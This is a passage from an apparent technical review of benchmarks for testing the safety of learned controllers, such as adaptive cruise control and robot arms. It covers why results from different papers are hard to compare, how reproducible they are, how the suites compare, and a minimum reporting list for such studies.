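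GlobalAutoRegs lists a draft guidance document that explains the requirements of the UN rules on automated driving systems with examples and covers frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility. Its drafters planned to refine it for the working party's September 2026 session. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as final proof that the technology is safe.

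Separate rules apply to factory robots. ISO 10218:2025 sets physical requirements, such as the protective separation distance. Simulation can help engineers plan a cell that meets them, but someone still has to measure distances and stopping times on the installed robot. The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The wording leaves open whether this includes networks that no longer change after training, such as most of the controllers in earlier sections.

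None of these standards and regulations appears to name a benchmark from the research literature. The omission seems deliberate in the UN rules, since Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft called for a safety case instead of setting a single performance threshold. A manufacturer could include a CARLA or nuPlan score in its safety case, but it would first have to show that the simulator represents its own car and operating conditions accurately enough.

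## Why results from different papers are hard to compare

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it down when the car ahead gets too close. ARCH-COMP's neural network category and the benchmark of Song and colleagues both test it and cite MathWorks' adaptive cruise control models as a source. In ARCH-COMP, all four tools proved in 2026 that the learned controller keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. In Song and colleagues' benchmark, one search algorithm made a learned controller fail in 25 of 30 trials. Both results can be right because the tests cover different controllers in different situations.

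### Two tests of adaptive cruise control

The controller in ARCH-COMP is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 s, it receives the set speed, the car's own speed, the desired time gap, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and it returns an acceleration. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car starts 79 to 100 m ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, then brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s². For 5 s, the distance between the cars must not fall below

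D_safe = 10 + 1.4v

where v is the speed of the car behind. At 30 m/s, this is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 m, so the car starts with about 27 m to spare. Sasaki and colleagues report proofs from CORA in 3.2 s, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 s, JuliaReach in 0.49 s and immrax in 0.12 s, though immrax again assumed continuous feedback.

This test is easy, because a car that ignored the lead car and held 30 m/s would also pass. The lead car starts out 2 m/s faster and takes about half a second to respond to the braking command, so after 5 s the gap has shrunk from 79 m to only about 68 m. It would fall below 52 m after about 6.8 s, when the test is already over. The proofs mainly rule out the network accelerating into the shrinking gap, though they do this for every starting state in the range.

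In Song and colleagues' benchmark, the search can vary the lead car's acceleration throughout a 50-second run. The hard safety requirement has the same form, in that the distance between the cars must never fall below the safe distance. The paper doesn't give the starting gap or the lead car's range of accelerations, so readers have to look for them in the published model. On 100 random input signals, the conventional and learned controllers were similarly safe. The table shows the number of trials, out of 30, in which each search algorithm then found a violation.

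| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (model predictive) | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

SOAR found nothing in 120 trials, or 36,000 simulations. A paper that used only SOAR would have reported four controllers without a known failure.

The combined controllers did better overall than the conventional one, but the situation-dependent switching that Song and colleagues recommend did worst of the combined schemes. It failed in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 6 for averaging the two commands and 2 for switching between them at random every 0.1 s. Eleven of the 13 failures came from CMA-ES, so a paper that didn't use that algorithm would have ranked the schemes differently.

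None of this contradicts the proofs, because they cover every starting state in a small range but only one behaviour of the lead car, and only for 5 s. The searches sample many behaviours over a period ten times as long. Even if both suites had used the same network and equations, the proofs would not cover a failure that occurs when the lead car brakes after 20 s. Only a failure of ARCH-COMP's own network within 5 s, from a permitted starting state and with the fixed braking command, would refute them.

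### Nine things that must match

Two results are directly comparable only if nine things match. The examples in the table come from the two cruise control benchmarks, and several use the imaginary car that always drives at 30 m/s.

| What must match | Example |
|---|---|
| Plant and version | If the lead car in ARCH-COMP responded to its braking command without delay, the gap after 5 s would be about 4.5 m smaller |
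| Controller weights | Searches broke the TD3 controller in 41 of 120 trials and the DDPG controller in two |
| Starting states | The car that holds 30 m/s passes from a gap of 79 m but would fail from 60 m |
| Allowed inputs | The same car would fail from 79 m if the lead car's braking command were −4 m/s² |
| Specification | At 30 m/s, a gap of 40 m violates the 52 m limit but satisfies a rule that forbids only collisions |
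| Control timing | A controller that acts every 0.5 s instead of every 0.1 s can respond 0.4 s later, which costs 4 m if the gap is closing at 10 m/s |
| Search budget | The DDPG controller's two failures took 144 and 147 simulations to find, so a limit of 100 would have given it a clean record |
| Seeds | CMA-ES broke the TD3 controller in 16 of 30 trials, so two papers that each ran one trial would disagree about half the time |
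| Metric | Nelder–Mead broke the TD3 controller in more trials than CMA-ES, but CMA-ES needed fewer simulations when it succeeded (31 against 108 on average) |

The averages in the last row leave out the unsuccessful trials, each of which used 300 simulations. With those trials included, Nelder–Mead needed about 168 simulations for each failure it found and CMA-ES needed about 293, so Nelder–Mead is the more efficient algorithm after all.

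The plant can differ even when two papers print the same equations. ARCH-COMP's benchmarks are in continuous time, but the organisers also define discrete-time versions using Euler's method, which follows the current slope for a fixed step. This makes undamped oscillations grow. For example, without its rotating weight, the cart on a spring in the TORA benchmark would swing with a constant amplitude. If it started at 0.9, Euler's method with 0.1 s steps would give an amplitude of about 2.4 after 20 s. TORA's first specification requires all states to stay within ±2 for 20 s, so the discrete-time cart would fail a requirement that the continuous-time one meets.

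Search budget and random seeds matter most when a paper reports finding no failures, and much less once a search has found one. If two papers use the same plant, controller, starting states, inputs, specification and timing, an input that makes the controller fail in one will also make it fail in the other, unless the simulator gives different results on repeated runs.

When papers differ in several of the nine factors, nobody can tell which factor caused the difference in results. A useful comparison changes one factor at a time. For example, the two controllers in ARCH-COMP's navigation task differ only in their training.

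### How often researchers share models and controllers

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers on learned controllers share their models, use a common benchmark or publish the trained controller. The available reviews provide only indirect evidence.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2020) is an early review of 83 papers from 2011 to 2018. Of these, 26 evaluated a method in practice and 51 only in experiments or simulations. Fifty-nine were not specific to one application, 13 concerned cars, and five concerned robots. Zhang and Li compared the papers' methods with the properties that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, requires of testing. Three papers addressed repeatability, and none addressed a precisely defined test configuration.

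For these two counts, Zhang and Li classified papers by their main contribution, so a paper could describe its configuration fully and still not be counted. They explain that the precision of test procedures was outside the scope of the papers they selected. The three papers on repeatability generate tests automatically, which does not mean that another laboratory could repeat their results. The review is good evidence that few researchers studied these problems at the time, but it does not show how many of the 83 experiments others could have repeated.

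*The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) provides a more direct test, though it covers software engineering in general. It examined 100 replication packages (the files researchers publish so that others can repeat a study) from the ICSE conference.

| Outcome | Packages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ran fully | 40 |
| Ran partly | 24 |
| Reproduced the original results completely | 14 |
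| Reproduced them in part | 16 |

Of the 100 packages, 14 were complete successes, a rate of 14% with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22%. Eight of the 14 needed no changes, five needed minor adjustments and one took major effort. One of the main obstacles was a lack of instructions for checking the results.

Song and colleagues presented their benchmark in ICSE's software engineering in practice track, so the sample has some relevance to learned control. The success rate for learned control could well be lower, because repeating an experiment may also require a Simulink licence, a particular version of a simulator or a powerful graphics processor. Either way, counting the papers that publish their code would greatly overstate how many results others can reproduce.

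Few public models are available. Yusuf and Gaaloul's collection contains only 31 AI-enabled Simulink controllers, though it may not include every suitable model, because they included as many AI-enabled controllers as conventional ones. A small pool makes it likely that different papers test the same systems, but this makes their results easier to compare only if they also use the same specifications and search budgets.

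Even the reviews are hard to compare. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) covers only driving and accepts only peer-reviewed publications in English from 2018 onwards. Zhang and Li included preprints, which made up 25 of their 83 papers. A trend plotted from both reviews' counts would partly reflect the change in selection rules. The newer review makes its selection easier to repeat by publishing its search string and a program that applies its rule for which publishers and venues qualify.

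### The main suites side by side

The table compares 12 of the main suites. "People" means people whom the machine could injure, such as workers or pedestrians.

| Suite | Domain | Learned component | Perception | People | Specification | Metric | Kind of result | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH-COMP, neural network category | Vehicles, aircraft, mechanical exercises | Supplied controllers | None | None | Reach or avoid a set of states within 40 s | Verdict and running time | Proof or counterexample | Public |
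| VNN-COMP | Aircraft advice, image recognition and others | Supplied networks, mostly without a plant | Images in some benchmarks | None | Conditions on inputs and outputs | Points for correct answers | Proof or counterexample | Public |
| Song and colleagues | Cars, a rocket, an engine, power and process plants | Supplied controllers | None | None | Five types of STL formula | Share of trials with a failure | Random runs and counterexamples | Public, needs Simulink |
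| ARCH-COMP, falsification category | Cars, aircraft, a pacemaker, a condenser | Supplied controllers in two models | None | None | STL formulas | Trials with a failure, simulations needed | Counterexamples | Public, mostly needs Simulink |
| Zhou and colleagues | Robot arm | Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | None | None | Task success, in STL | Success rate, trials with a failure | Random runs and counterexamples | Public, needs Isaac Sim |
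| human-robot-gym | Robot arm beside a person | User's controller | None | Recorded movements | Complete the task, with an optional guard against contact | Reward and task success | Simulated runs | Open source |
| Tennessee Eastman process | Chemical plant | User's controller | None | None | Operating and shutdown limits | No standard one | Simulated runs | Public |
| CARLA Leaderboard and Bench2Drive | Driving | Entrant's driving system | Cameras and other sensors | Pedestrians | List of infractions | Driving score or success rate | Simulated runs | Open source |
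| SafeBench | Driving | Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | Cameras in some tests | Pedestrians | Ten measures of safety, completion and style | Weighted score | Runs with hostile traffic | Open source |
| SBFT road generation, 2024 | Lane keeping | Supplied driver (Dave-2) | Camera | None | Stay in the lane | Number and variety of failures | Counterexamples | Needs BeamNG.tech, free for many researchers |
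| nuPlan | Driving | Entrant's planner | None | Recorded pedestrians | Collisions, road limits, progress, comfort | Penalties times a weighted average | Simulated runs in recorded scenes | Public |
| NAVSIM | Driving | Entrant's planner | Cameras and laser scanners | Recorded pedestrians | Similar to nuPlan | Penalties times a weighted average | Scored four-second paths | Public |

The largest gap is in tests for factories. The only three rows that combine perception with people are about driving. Among the suites with robots or process plants, only human-robot-gym includes a person, and none tests a controller that relies on cameras. A developer whose robot uses a camera to avoid workers would have to build most of the test themselves, including the requirement for protective separation.

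Neither of the two suites that produce proofs includes people. A proof must assume a set of movements each person might make, and a set large enough to include a stumble may leave stopping as the controller's only safe action. Proofs for robot cells therefore tend to cover a guard that can always stop the arm, as in *A General Safety Framework*, rather than the learned controller.

The suites also differ in what they evaluate. In ARCH-COMP, VNN-COMP and the SBFT competition, the organisers supply the networks and compare the tools that analyse them. The CARLA Leaderboard, nuPlan and NAVSIM score the driving system or planner that each entrant submits. A low CARLA score is therefore a poor result for the driving system, but if CORA fails to verify the docking controller, that is a poor result for CORA and may not show whether the controller is safe. A sentence such as "the system achieved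 90% on a safety benchmark" could describe either an analysis tool or a driving system.

Few rows in the table share both a specification and a metric. nuPlan and NAVSIM come closest, but they differ in test length and in whether errors can build up. There is no sound way to convert results from one row to another.

### What shared formats, controllers and hardware can fix

A published network may not fully define a controller, because the command may be an adjusted version of the network's output. In the TORA benchmark, the command for one controller is the output minus 10, and for the other two it is 11 times the output. In the unicycle benchmark, each command is the output minus 20. A team that loads the network but overlooks this adjustment will test a different controller. The docking benchmark avoids the problem by building such adjustments into the network as extra layers. A shared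 file format would remove many accidental differences of this kind.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single file for each benchmark that would give the control period, the specification and how the controller and plant are connected. If the file also held the equations, the weights, the starting states and the allowed inputs, two teams using it would be working on the same problem, though they could still use different search budgets, seeds and metrics. The approach suits small plants better than driving, where the software that controls other road users does not fit in a short file. For driving, the nearest equivalent is a sealed software container with the exact versions of the simulator, the map and the traffic model.

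Publishing a fixed controller allows a fair comparison of tools but not of training methods, because results vary between training runs. To compare two methods, researchers need several controllers from each, trained with different seeds. For the pendulum benchmarks, ARCH-COMP provides the training code as well as the networks, so others could train more controllers.

Common hardware makes running times comparable from year to year, so the drop in JuliaReach's time for the first TORA controller, from 232 s in 2025 to 66 s in 2026, must come from its rewritten code. Different tools are still hard to compare. JuliaReach divided TORA's starting set into 240 boxes and analysed them one at a time, although it could have analysed them in parallel on the server's 64 cores. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. CROWN-Reach was three times as fast as CORA on the standard navigation controller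 but took about 100 times as long on the quadrotor (3,466 s against 33 s).

Of these remedies, independent validation probably offers the most benefit for the effort. Rerunning a reported failure takes one simulation, and such reruns have caught real errors in the falsification competition. Validating a result that reports no failures takes far more work, because the validator would have to repeat the whole search. A rerun in the same simulator also cannot show whether the failure would occur in another simulator or on hardware.

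### Tuning to the benchmark

The main objection to fixed benchmarks is that people tune their work to them, as CORA's developers did for all the benchmarks in 2026. Tuning does not weaken the proofs, because a proof is valid even if it needed carefully chosen settings.

Tuning a controller on the same benchmark that evaluates it can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 controllers that each fail in 10% of runs, tests each one on 50 random runs, and publishes the one with the fewest failures. There is about an even chance that the published controller failed at most once, which would suggest a failure rate of 2% or less. The same thing happens without tuning when 20 teams each submit one controller to a leaderboard and readers look only at the winner. Testing the chosen controller on fresh runs would correct the estimate.

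Replacing the benchmarks every year would reduce tuning but make it impossible to measure progress. Sasaki and colleagues kept all 12 for this reason and because several remain unsolved, though they would also like harder ones with larger networks. A competition can limit tuning and still measure progress if it keeps a public set and adds a few secret instances each year, like those ARCH-COMP has begun to use for linear systems. The organisers should publish the secret instances afterwards so that outsiders can check them for mistakes.

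### A minimum reporting list

Most of what a reader needs in order to compare two results would fit on one page. A paper that tests a learned controller for safety should report at least the following:

1. The plant model, with the versions of the model and the simulator, the numerical solver and its step size.
2. The trained weights, any scaling of the network's inputs and outputs, and any guard that can override its commands.
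3. How many controllers the researchers trained and how they chose the one they tested.
4. The range of starting states, and the distribution if they drew them at random.
5. The form and limits of every input, including how other road users or nearby people move and whether they react.
6. The specification as a formula, with units, thresholds and time window, and the values assumed for quantities such as walking speed, reaction time and braking.
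7. The control period, any delays, and whether the controller holds its command between updates.
8. The name, version and settings of the verification or search tool, its limit on simulations or time, the hardware, and the number of simulations used for tuning.
9. The random seeds, the number of repetitions and the result of each one, including runs that crashed or that the researchers discarded.
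10. The number of runs and the number of violations, the worst margin, and a measure of how well the controller did its job.
11. The exact input behind every reported failure, in a file that others can rerun.
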